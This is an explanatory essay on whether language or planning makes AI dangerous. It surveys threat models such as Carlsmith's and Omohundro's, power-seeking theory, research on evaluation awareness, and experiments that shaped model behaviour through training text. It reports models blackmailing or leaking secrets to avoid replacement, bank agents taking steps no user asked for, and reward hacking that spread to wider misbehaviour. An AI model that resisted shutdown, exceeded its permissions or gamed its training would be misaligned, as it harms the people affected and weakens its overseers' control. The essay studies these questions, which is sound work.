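# Is language the capability that makes AI dangerous?

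## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Writers on AI safety, the field that studies how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, disagree about whether language is the capability that makes AI dangerous. The dispute arose because today's most capable AI systems learned mainly from text. Some writers hold that mastering language is the decisive step towards catastrophe, others that planning is the decisive step and language came late, and others that language makes AI safer than the alternatives would be. "Language" here means natural human language, whether spoken, signed or written. Computer code and DNA are also strings of symbols, but counting them as language would partly answer the question in advance, because nearly every digital system would then have some language.

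Stockfish is a free chess program that beats every human player but poses no danger to anyone. According to its developers, version 18 plays better than any human even on old or low-end hardware, and can search more than 500 million positions a second on the fastest machines. Version 19 gained up to 44 more points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another.

The other system is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for a user through actions such as clicking, typing and sending messages. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that large US banks had found outside agents operating in customers' accounts. Usually the customers had shared their login details, which most banks forbid. Some agents had contacted call centres, and some appeared to take steps that no user had asked for. The report relies on unnamed sources, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson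 said the bank had seen no "rogue AI agents" on its platforms. Still, several banks have begun to restrict such agents, and many cannot tell whether a user is directing an agent.

The bank agents differ from Stockfish in several ways besides language. They can attempt many kinds of task, while Stockfish can attempt only one. They also draw on a good deal of information about banks and call centres, and somebody has given them a password. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) lists three features of an AI system's surroundings that affect how much harm it could do if people lost control of it: how critical the systems around it are, what it has access to, and what it has permission to do. Most banks are moving towards read-only access, which lets an agent see an account without moving money. This leaves the agent's language ability unchanged but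 greatly reduces its power to do damage. Stockfish, however, could not use a password if it were given one. The comparison therefore suggests that access matters, but makes little difference to a system that cannot use it. Because the agents and Stockfish differ in so many ways, comparing them cannot show how much of the difference in danger is due to language.

### Kinds of AI system

A language model is an AI model that developers train mainly to predict text, and the name still applies to later versions that also handle images or actions. Most agents now in use are built on one. A non-language AI system learns without human text. For example, Stockfish's developers train its neural network on hundreds of billions of chess positions scored by another chess program. Game-playing agents and protein models are also non-language systems.

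Reinforcement learning is a training method that can be used on different kinds of system. The system tries things, and training makes the behavior that earned reward more likely. Developers have used it to build game-playing programs from scratch, and they also use it on language models that have already been trained on text, for instance by rewarding correct mathematical proofs.

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, often after a given action. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) requires a world model, at minimum, to represent the current state and predict how the environment changes under the actions available to the agent. Some robots have a separate component that does this. In others, the world model may be implicit in a language model that has learned from large amounts of data how objects usually behave. "World model" and "language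 model" are therefore not opposites, though writers sometimes use them as if they were.

Systems that combine a language model with other programs are also common. Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026) observe in *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* that the strongest available agents in game playing and robotics are not language models, but that developers increasingly use language models to coordinate specialised programs. Developers usually connect the two by putting the specialised program's internal state into words at every step, which loses much of the detail. Harini and colleagues instead feed that state directly into the language model, and they test this on chess tasks that neither system can solve alone. A system that is harmless by itself may therefore become part of a larger system that uses language.

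### Threat models

To find out what language contributes to a possible harm, we have to ask which capabilities each step of the harm requires. This kind of account is called a threat model. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), describes threat modelling as a structured search for the causal pathways by which someone could use AI to produce a catastrophe, with each scenario described in terms of tasks, capabilities and tools. The framework warns that these pathways are often extremely complex and involve much besides the AI model. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order, as examples of the scale of a catastrophe.

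A bank theft falls far short of that, but it shows the method. To empty an account, an AI agent must get the login details, navigate the website, pass a security check that may involve a phone call, and transfer the money, all before anyone stops it. The phone call requires language. The website requires some reading, or at least a learned routine for that site. The transfer requires permission, and if the bank has switched that permission off, the agent's skill with language can't replace it. The agent also needs to plan so that it can keep the steps in order when one fails.

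The same exercise for a catastrophe gives a longer list. Bengio and colleagues name seven capabilities that could matter if AI systems were to escape human control:

- acting autonomously on plans
- deception
- inferring what people believe and want
- awareness of the system's own situation
- evading oversight
- persuasion
- self-replication

Language as such does not appear. Persuasion comes closest, because their definition of it requires communication. They define deception as any behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, which a silent system could also do.

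### Carlsmith's three conditions

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the most careful description of what a dangerous AI system would have to be like. It addresses one worry, that AI systems with faulty objectives might seek power over people and keep it permanently. The systems that could do this have three properties.

Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that "grant significant power in today's world". Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, business, military and political strategy, and persuasion or manipulation. Chess probably wouldn't count, because playing it well grants little power.

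A system engages in agentic planning if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. The standard case is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The person uses a model of which actions lead to which outcomes to pick actions whose outcomes score well by some criterion. Carlsmith counts any system that resembles this closely enough for the same predictions to work, whatever its internal mechanism. By that standard, the game programs AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero are agentic planners, and a thermostat is not. A text model that writes an excellent business plan on request does not qualify either, unless it writes the plan to advance some objective of its own.

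Strategic awareness requires a world model good enough to predict the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the environment. Carlsmith's rough test is whether the system plans with a model that could be used to answer certain questions about as well as a human could, such as what would happen if the system had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo fails because its model covers only the Go board. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars fail too.

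Stockfish plans in the same sense as AlphaZero, because it searches through possible moves for the ones that lead to a win. But it lacks strategic awareness, and its great skill at chess gives it no power. Searching five billion positions a second would not change this, because it would still only be playing chess.

Language is not among the conditions, or among the more detailed requirements Carlsmith sets out in a later essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. The system's planning must drive its behaviour, which does not follow from an ability to plan, because a language model might be able to plan while something else determines what it writes. The system must also stick to a plan long enough to complete it, and its search must include plans for gaining power. It has to care about outcomes far enough ahead for power to be useful. An agent with ten minutes to finish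 a coding task, for example, gains little by hacking into more computers. Finally, seeking power must look better to the system, all things considered, than the alternatives. Carlsmith thinks existing AI agents already meet many of the requirements concerning agency and time horizon, but is much less sure about the incentives.

Language may still matter, because the conditions describe what a dangerous system can do but not how it gained those abilities. If reading the world's text is the only practical way to learn what power is and how people hold it, then strategic awareness depends on language, even though its definition never mentions language. The conditions also cover only systems that seek power themselves. When a person misuses an AI system, the person can supply the planning and strategic awareness, so the system needs only the dangerous skill. A biological design model could be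 a threat in this way without meeting two of the three conditions.

### What language does for an AI system

Much of the disagreement comes from treating language as one thing when it does at least three jobs.

Language is training data for AI models. Text records what people have found out, so a model trained to predict it learns a lot about chemistry, contract law and office politics. Neither one person's life nor any amount of practice at a board game would supply the same material.

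Language can also be a medium for thinking. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, a technique called chain of thought. Bengio and colleagues quote passages in which OpenAI's o3 model works through a task in words and writes that the task might be a test.

Language is also a means of acting on people and institutions. People use words to get a password reset, a payment approved or a colleague dismissed. This differs from merely handling text, as *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates. In that study, language models played chess, poker and Werewolf, a party game in which eight players discuss whom to vote out while two of them, secretly werewolves, try to survive. In all three games, the models received the situation as text and replied in text. But a model could win by what it told the other players only in Werewolf. Chess and poker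 gave players no channel for talking to each other, so a move would have had the same effect if a mechanical arm had made it.

A system can have one of these without the others. For example, a robot controller built on a language model may have learned what it knows about kitchens from text but act on the world only through its motors.

### Three meanings of "uniquely"

People who call language uniquely dangerous may mean any of three things: that AI cannot be dangerous without it (necessity), that enough of it makes an AI system dangerous whatever else the system lacks (sufficiency), or that language ability is the best warning sign that a system is dangerous (evidence). Each claim can be true of one function of language and false of another.

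If a theft depends on talking a call-centre worker into something, language as a means of acting is necessary for that step. Language as a medium for thinking is not necessary for all planning, because MuZero learns a model of chess, Go, shogi or an Atari game and plans with it without using words. Games are narrow settings, however, so MuZero's success does not show whether open-ended planning, for new goals, in new domains and over long periods, can also be done without language.

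Language as a means of acting is sufficient for some modest harms, such as phishing, in which a deceptive message tricks someone into giving away a password. If a criminal chooses the target and sends the message, the AI system only has to contribute persuasive writing. Language as training data is not sufficient, because a system like Carlsmith's writer of business plans could have been trained on every book on commerce and still do nothing until somebody asks.

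The claim about warning signs matters in practice because European guidelines partly use the ability to generate language to decide which models count as general-purpose. Language as a store of knowledge is a fairly good warning sign, since a system that can explain in detail how people would go about shutting it down has at least the knowledge that strategic awareness would draw on. Fluent output is a poor guide to planning ability, judging by the chess results of Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues. All the models they tested, which were current in February 2026, write fluent prose, so someone judging them by their conversation would not have predicted that Gemini 3 Pro Preview would rate 1325 on the study's internal Elo scale and Claude Opus 4.5 only 236. Under the usual Elo formula, that gap of 1,089 points gives the stronger player an expected score of about 0.998 per game. Chess is only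 one kind of planning, though, and a model that is weak at it may plan a software project well.

### Why animals are useful evidence

In today's leading AI systems, language, broad knowledge, planning and access to tools tend to arrive together, so it is hard to tell which of them is responsible for any danger. Animals can help separate these abilities, because they perceive, move, learn, compete and in some cases perhaps plan, all without human language. Studying them can show which abilities occur together without language and which occur separately. If some animal planned for distant and unfamiliar goals, that would show that such planning does not require language. Finding no such animal would be weaker evidence that it does, because animals differ from people in much besides language and a machine need not share their limits. The evidence is also easy to misread. Carlsmith remarks that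 the extent of planning behind many animal behaviours is as unclear as it is in text models. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes both underestimates and overestimates of animals' abilities. Early studies concluded that dogs cannot keep track of a hidden object that someone moves out of sight, but later work found that the container used to move the object had distracted them, and other tests suggest that they can. Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic until investigators found that he was responding to cues his owner gave unknowingly.

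## The case that language is what makes AI dangerous

People decide what happens to chimpanzees, even though chimpanzees are much stronger. The historian Yuval Noah Harari attributes human dominance to language, and since 2023 he has argued that AI systems are gaining the same advantage. His argument is about how words can affect people and institutions. Another argument for language as the decisive capability is that reading gives an AI system broad, humanlike intelligence and knowledge of how people hold power, including their power over AI.

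### Words as a route to power

Language is the operating system of civilisation, according to Harari, in *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization* (2023). Human rights are not in anyone's DNA, because people created them by telling stories and writing laws. Money is similar. More than 90% of it is only information on computers, and it has value because of what bankers and finance ministers say about it. Harari took the argument further at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, in a talk that Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) transcribes. Set out in steps, it runs roughly like this:

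1. People took over the world by getting huge numbers of strangers to cooperate, and they did it with words.
2. Law, money, religion and politics consist largely of words.
3. AI systems are becoming better with words than people are.
4. Whoever is best with words can take control of what consists of words.
5. So AI systems can take control of law, money, religion and politics, and they need no body to do it.

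Harari never defends the fourth step separately, but his conclusion depends on it. The first step is plausible. Soldiers carry the weapons, as he points out, but somebody has to persuade thousands of strangers to form an army, and rulers are rarely the physically strongest people in a group.

The fourth step is much weaker. A court judgment has effects because of who issued it and because bailiffs, banks and usually the losing party act on it, so a flawless judgment written by a novelist would send nobody to prison. Harari gives the example of Judaism, where he thinks people have authority because they have learned the words in books, which an AI system can remember far better. But learning only qualifies someone to be a rabbi, and a congregation still has to choose one. Similarly, people can learn from library books how coups succeed, but that knowledge alone doesn't enable them to carry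 one out.

Harari seems to see the gap, because he ends his Davos talk by asking whether countries will recognise AI systems as legal persons, able to own property and file lawsuits. That question would hardly matter if skill with words gave AI power by itself. He adds that recognition can also come by default, since bots have acted as persons on social media for at least a decade without anyone really deciding to allow it. This is a better argument than the original one. The bank customers who gave AI agents their passwords, against the banks' rules, were granting power in this way.

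An AI system also wouldn't need a position of power if it could influence the people who hold one. Harari cites Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who lost his job after publicly claiming in June 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient. If a chatbot can lead someone to risk a lucrative job, Harari asks, what else could it lead people to do? The case is less alarming than he makes it sound, because LaMDA gained no power from it and Google kept control of the chatbot. Harari also names Sam Bankman-Fried, Elizabeth Holmes and Bernie Madoff as people who were good at telling stories and poor at creating value. They raised billions with their stories, but all three went to prison. People who grant power because of a story can often take it back when they stop believing it. To cause a catastrophe, AI persuasion would have to be strong or widespread enough to prevent that. Researchers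 can measure how much AI messages influence people, but Harari offers no measurements.

Anthropic's 2025 *agentic misalignment* experiments tested a purely verbal route to harm more directly. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, placed models from several developers in fictional firms, gave them harmless business goals, and let them read sensitive information and send emails. Models from every developer sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid being replaced or to achieve their goal. They needed no physical body to do this, but they did need the sensitive information and email access that the experimenters had given them.

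Harari's argument rests on agency as well as language. At Davos he said that the most important thing to know about AI is that it is an agent, which makes decisions by itself. He illustrated this with the half-legendary British king Vortigern, who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight his enemies and then lost the country to them. The mercenaries won because they could fight and wanted the land, not because they were eloquent. Harari also wondered whether words are losing their power to change the world, which would make mastery of them less valuable. The part of his argument that holds up is that language gives an agent a way into institutions that a machine without language would lack. Language is therefore necessary for some routes to power, but it is not sufficient for any of the major ones.

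### Text as a model of the human world

Harari takes it for granted that AI systems are good with words. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) argue in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* that language may be a key ingredient of general intelligence, which would help explain why skill with words brings so many other skills. They make no claim about danger. But anyone who thinks language is the dangerous capability needs an argument like theirs, because a system that only talked well would be a limited threat.

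The clearest example from Lupyan and colleagues is number words. They think that very few people, if any, could invent these words on their own, yet children pick them up as they learn to talk. Most people can see at a glance that a plate holds three biscuits, but to know that it holds seventeen they have to count, and counting takes a list of words in a fixed order. People without number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even if they live in a society where everyone else counts.

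Every language contains thousands of ready-made abstractions. Words such as "mortgage", "alibi" and "quorum" each express in a few letters an idea that many people took a long time to work out, and a learner can acquire that idea without repeating the work. Lupyan and colleagues therefore describe vocabularies as compression schemes and products of collective intelligence.

The same applies to a machine that learns to predict text. It can predict "morning" after "good" with little more than a record of which words tend to follow which. But being able to subtract helps it finish the sentence "She had seventeen eggs and dropped five, which left", and some idea of what suspects want and what detectives know helps it predict what a suspect says after her alibi collapses. Given a large enough body of text, a powerful learner reduces its errors by learning the structure of the world as the people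 writing saw it.

Lupyan and colleagues also make a prediction that could prove them wrong. AI systems trained without language should be able to develop the kinds of intelligence that animals have, and other data should usually serve better than text for that purpose. But these systems should struggle with three things that are more distinctively human:

- a sophisticated theory of mind, meaning the ability to work out what others believe and want
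- reasoning about relations and analogies
- learning a wide range of skills that have nothing to do with survival

They say the proper test is to compare systems trained on language with systems trained only on other data, using nonverbal versions of the same tasks.

If the prediction is right, language would be necessary in practice for the most worrying kind of system, as training data rather than as a means of communication. A system without theory of mind would be bad at anticipating what its overseers would notice, and one that could not learn widely would be unlikely to meet Carlsmith's condition of strategic awareness.

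However, the success of language models shows only that large amounts of text and computing power are enough to produce many of these abilities, not that text is required. Text is also plentiful and easy to process, and developers have spent enormous sums on it, so the results so far are not a fair comparison with the alternatives.

Researchers also disagree about whether human thought depends on language. Fedorenko and other neuroscientists have found that the brain's language areas are not active when people do arithmetic or think about other minds, and they conclude that language serves communication rather than thought. Lupyan and colleagues reply that an adult can use an ability without language and still have needed language to develop it, and they cite studies of aphasia and of deaf children without a sign language. If they are right, a robot might likewise owe its understanding of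 people to text, even if it never produces a word.

### What models know about their own situation

Language models are trained on text about elections, embezzlement and computer networks. In recent years, that text has also described AI models, the companies that own them and the tests those companies run. A language model can therefore hardly avoid learning that a company owns the computer it runs on, which MuZero could never learn from playing Go.

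*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) divides this kind of knowledge into five levels: recognising that one is an AI, telling a test from real use, understanding how one was trained, reasoning about how one's outputs will affect one's own future, and predicting one's own behaviour. The paper calls the fourth level "strategic awareness", a narrower use of the term than Carlsmith's because it covers only what happens to the system itself. According to the paper, leading models have firmly reached the first level and are beginning to reach the second. That assessment is based on studies from 2024 and is probably out of date.

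There is newer evidence on models' ability to tell tests from real use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes work that found Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise tests of whether it behaved as its developers intended, and could often identify their exact purpose. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six openly available models using 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study by Hua and colleagues. In each pair, one prompt suggested a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They measured the average difference in each model's internal activity between the two kinds of prompt, then checked whether this difference also separated real user conversations from questions in a published honesty test.

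The measure distinguished test questions from real conversations moderately well. Given a random test question and a random real conversation, it ranked them correctly more than 70% of the time in every model, compared with 50% for guessing. That figure comes from the best layer of each network, and at several layers the measure did worse than guessing. Test questions are also written differently from ordinary chat, so the measure may be partly detecting style.

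Two further results matter more for the argument about text. Heidari and colleagues examined one family of models at each stage of training. The separation was already present in the base model, which had only learned to predict text, and it became sharper after training on example conversations. The models also rarely mentioned tests, and an AI judge found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. When the researchers artificially strengthened the internal signal in some models, those models mentioned tests more often, so the signal does affect what models write.

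The problem is more obvious in some leading models. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one of them because it remarked so often on being tested that the results were unreliable. Still, recognising a test is a modest achievement, and a model can do it without knowing how to take control.

### What happens when developers change the text

If text gives models their picture of AI, changing the text should change the models. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text. For another, they removed documents about AI, using a filter that flagged 9.3% of the main training data. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model's training and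 behaving well for the other's.

They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of which would help an AI system gain resources, avoid shutdown or deceive its overseers. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model chose that action. The artificial documents covered the situations in the first column but not those in the second.

| Training text | Situations the documents covered | Situations they did not cover |
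|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that picks at random between two options scores 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% is weak evidence that stories of bad AI do harm. After further training to be helpful and safe, the model trained on those stories did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The fall to 9% is much more impressive, and the benefit lasted. After the same further training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about good AI chose badly in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models are small and that picking an option is very different from carrying it out.

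Anthropic has since reported something similar in a much more capable model. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude models had resorted to blackmail in the company's earlier experiments. They concluded that safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, so in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on expectations about AI from its original training text, probably drawn largely from science fiction. When they added documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, along with stories of AI systems behaving admirably, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. This does not prove that science fiction caused the blackmail, because the added documents could have reduced it whatever the cause. The filtering experiment is better evidence about causes because it removed the text suspected of causing the behavior.

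Text can also affect how one bad habit spreads to others. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which found that models that learned to cheat on their training tasks began to misbehave more widely. Adding documents that broke the association between cheating and bad behaviour eliminated the wider misbehaviour.

A model can learn harmful behavior from stories about people, so removing everything written about AI from its training data would not remove every source of that behavior. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which every character was human. In 100 of them, a helpful character responded to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. After this training, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which a user insulted it, up from 0.3% before, and in none where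 the user stayed polite. In another experiment, a different model became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks after training on stories that showed a character's dislike of spreadsheets only through body language.

A model can thus pick up traits from text about people and apply them to itself. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model trained on nothing published after 1930, which could presumably do the same. Its training text contains no descriptions of chatbots, but probably includes many of blackmail.

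### Leaving people out

Before language models became dominant, some researchers concluded that if knowledge of people makes AI dangerous, AI should be built without it. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made this case in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), which uses "human model" to mean anything a system has learned about how people think, choose or approve.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that an AI system's work is harder to check if the system has learned what people approve of. Suppose a system designs a city's transport network and reviewers like the plan. If the system doesn't model people at all, the reviewers' approval is fair evidence that the plan is good. But if it has learned what people approve of, they may like the plan because the system is skilled at producing plans that look good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exams instead of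 the subject. They also worry that programming errors could do more harm in a system that models people in detail than in one that models only puzzles, because "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space".

A 2020 proposal called STEM AI applied this idea to science. Developers would train a powerful system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internals to make sure it was not thinking about anything else. Such a system would know too little about people to trick them easily, but it might still cure diseases. The proposal had admitted weaknesses. The system might design other systems that did think about people, and it could not help make AI safe for people, since that requires thinking about them. It might also give its owners dangerous technology.

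Kumar and Garrabrant had observed that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. But developers trained today's most capable systems on human text, and they generally get help with mathematics and science by training those systems further. Kumar and Garrabrant had foreseen much of the difficulty of avoiding models of humans. It is hard to tell a system what you want if it knows nothing about wanting, and even a transport plan or a puzzle carries information about the people it is for. If Lupyan and colleagues are right, the difficulty goes deeper, because the proposals leave out the material that makes a system generally capable.

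Data filtering is a more modest version of the idea. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from training text token by token. Their largest models were about as good at medicine as if they had been trained on unfiltered text with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. So a developer can filter out a subject, at least one that is fairly easy to separate from the rest of the text. Human behaviour is not such a subject, because it appears in cookery books and software manuals as well as in novels.

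### Fluency without lasting goals

Even if text supplies broad ability and a good understanding of power, a system could have both and still have no goal that outlasts a conversation. Carlsmith's writer of business plans is like this, and some of the evidence above suggests that language models are partly like it too. Kutasov and colleagues changed the name of the AI in one of their test scenarios and found that the model misbehaved considerably more often under other names than as Claude. We would not expect an agent with a settled aim of its own to drop or adopt that aim when its name changed. The model seems to have been continuing a story, and its behavior depended on which character it was playing. The model in *Story Imprinting* likewise gave bad advice after an insult and good advice otherwise, which looks more like a reaction to the insult than part of a plan.

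Defenders of the language view can answer that a role does real damage while it lasts. Leaking a document takes one email, and the victim is harmed whether or not the sender had a lasting goal. This answer works for harms that take a few minutes, but in a takeover that needs months of work, the role would have to survive thousands of steps, many setbacks and probably several changes of task. Learning to predict text doesn't obviously produce that persistence, because text contains both patient schemers and people who give up quickly, and a good predictor has to be able to continue both. The same instability limits how far anyone can trust good behaviour. Claude's safety training worked in ordinary chat but failed to carry over when the model had tools and a job to do.

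## The case that planning matters and language is a late addition

Some leading AI researchers think intelligence is mostly the pursuit of goals, which a pure text predictor doesn't obviously do. On their view, animals had the main part of intelligence long before anyone spoke. If planning is also what makes an intelligent system dangerous, mastery of language is a poor sign of how close we are to dangerous AI.

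### Squirrels and cats

In *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel spoke with Sutton, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Patel argued that AI researchers should study what makes humans special, because no other animal can go to the moon or make semiconductors. Sutton thought the opposite was obvious. If we understood a squirrel, he said, we would be "almost all the way there to understanding human intelligence", because "the language part is just a small veneer on the surface". He was talking about understanding intelligence, though people often repeat his remark as a claim that we would be almost done, which sounds like a forecast about building AI. He was not talking about danger.

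Sutton's argument starts from the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Sutton doesn't count predicting the next word as a goal, because the prediction doesn't change what comes next. A language model learns what a person did in some situation, rather than learning from the results of its own actions, as a squirrel does when it jumps. Sutton's ideal agent has four parts, none of which needs words: a policy that chooses actions, a value function that estimates how well things are going, perception, and a model of what each action would lead to. The value function lets a distant goal guide small steps. When a chess program captures a piece, its estimated chance of winning goes up, and that rise rewards the capture long before the game ends. Sutton thinks the same mechanism could guide someone through ten years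 of building a company.

Sutton has since given language a larger share. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, he put the fluent use of language at "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He and Javed, his former student, founded Oak Lab in July 2026 to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, they eventually want a trillion-parameter agent that runs on 20 watts. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) summarises the design Sutton presented that year, which calls for world models and planning as well as continual learning. Sutton told Sequoia that no AI system yet learns a model and then plans with it, though he allowed that there might be an odd counterexample, and MuZero is one. Javed made the narrower claim that no system plans with abstractions it has discovered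 for itself, which is harder to refute.

Yann LeCun, another Turing Award winner, told a Paris conference in July 2026 that machines cannot do what a ten-year-old can do, "or even what a cat can do" (quoted in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*). According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, his evidence is that nobody can buy a domestic robot or a car that drives itself everywhere. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he limited the comparison to certain abilities, saying that current AI does not come close to animals "at least in their understanding of the physical world and ability to plan".

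LeCun blames the training data. All the text on the internet comes to about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, and he estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much through the eyes alone, or nearly two megabytes a second for eleven waking hours a day. But bytes of video and text are hard to compare, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical and a sentence may hold the result of years of work. Children born blind also take in far fewer bytes and still grow up with ordinary intelligence.

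His company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to build world models from video and other sensor data. Its systems learn an abstract description of a scene and predict how that description will change, ignoring details nobody could predict, such as where each droplet from a dropped bottle will land. They can then search for a series of actions whose predicted result matches a given goal. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, reports a study in which LeCun and Randall Balestriero argue that a small model can form a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. Sina's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported at the end of November that LeCun still held that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

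Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) describes a lecture in which LeCun said that agents might be dangerous if they act without being able to predict the consequences, and that world models would make their actions safer. He does not think that planning makes AI dangerous. He has a point about accidents, since a robot that knows a glass will break can avoid dropping it. But the same foresight would also help a system with a bad goal, so a better world model could reduce accidents while increasing the harm from bad goals.

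### How old is the hard part?

The evolutionary argument behind both comparisons comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children* (1988), he observed that computers could do well at checkers and intelligence tests, while no robot could see or move as well as a one-year-old. He argued that evolution had greatly refined sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, because animals that saw or moved badly died young. Abstract thought, by contrast, was "a new trick", perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and held that it works only because much older, mostly unconscious knowledge supports it. Sutton also used the image of a veneer in 2025.

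Language is much newer than vertebrates, which have existed for roughly 500 million years. If language is 200,000 years old, which is one of many estimates, it has existed for only the last 0.04% of that time. If it is ten times older, the figure is still only 0.4%.

Moravec argues that old abilities are hard to engineer and recent ones are comparatively easy. He also argues that the recent abilities can't work without the old ones.

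We can infer how hard an ability was to evolve from its age only if evolution was working on it for most of the time before it appeared. That is doubtful for language. Nothing selected fish for grammar, so language's late arrival doesn't show whether it was hard or easy to evolve. The eye also shows the risk of inferring difficulty from dates. Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger estimated in 1994 that a patch of light-sensitive skin could evolve into a camera eye in under 400,000 generations, a tiny part of the time that animals have had eyes. Their estimate covers only the optics, and the brain's processing of images may well have taken much longer to evolve.

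If we judge difficulty by how rarely an ability evolved rather than by its age, language looks harder than sight. Eyes evolved independently dozens of times, while full language seems to have appeared in only one surviving lineage. Language may have needed an unusual combination of earlier abilities, in which case the last step was quick only because those abilities had already taken a long time to evolve.

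Finally, what is hard for evolution need not be hard for an engineer. Evolution had to produce language without examples to copy, while AI developers could train models on human writing from the internet.

### Threat models with no premise about language

The argument that planning is dangerous is older than today's language models. Steve Omohundro gave an influential version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which opens with a chess-playing robot. Suppose the robot chooses whatever actions it expects to win the most games. It can't win games while switched off, so plans that keep it running score better than plans that let people switch it off. More computing power would improve its chess, so plans for getting more computers score well too. Nobody has to program the robot to preserve itself or acquire hardware. Omohundro concluded that such tendencies will appear in sufficiently advanced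 goal-seeking systems unless designers explicitly counteract them.

Omohundro's conclusion applies only to a planner that knows about itself, its hardware and the people around it. This knowledge is roughly what Carlsmith later called strategic awareness, and Stockfish lacks it.

Nick Bostrom generalised the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not have goals we would recognise as worthwhile. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims help with nearly all final goals. A system whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to prove theorems would both do better if they stayed in existence, kept their present goals, became more intelligent, improved their technology and acquired resources. Bostrom uses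 "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends.

Bostrom's later book, *Superintelligence* (2014), does discuss language, as part of social manipulation, one of six abilities he lists that could give an AI system great power. The others are improving its own intelligence, strategy, hacking, technological research and making money. A confined system might talk its guards into connecting it to the internet, but it might also hack its way out, so persuasion is useful in Bostrom's scenario but not essential.

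*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) expresses the core of the idea mathematically. In a simplified example, an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. Each of the four final states has a reward drawn at random from the same range. Shutdown will have the highest reward a quarter of the time, so an agent that always chooses the best outcome will stay on the other three quarters of the time. With 99 alternatives to shutdown, it will stay on 99% of the time. The example includes states, actions and rewards, but no words. These percentages are not forecasts, because the example assumes perfect planning and random goals, and a trained AI system has neither.

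In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, reads AGI, usually short for "artificial general intelligence", as "autonomous general intelligence". He thinks the danger comes from combining high levels of three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling many kinds of task and adapting to new ones), and intelligence (competence at mental work). A protein model has a narrow kind of intelligence and almost no autonomy. A driverless taxi acts independently but can do only one job. An ordinary chatbot may be general and intelligent, but it waits for instructions. A chatbot that is connected to tools and works unsupervised for a week comes much closer to having all three properties.

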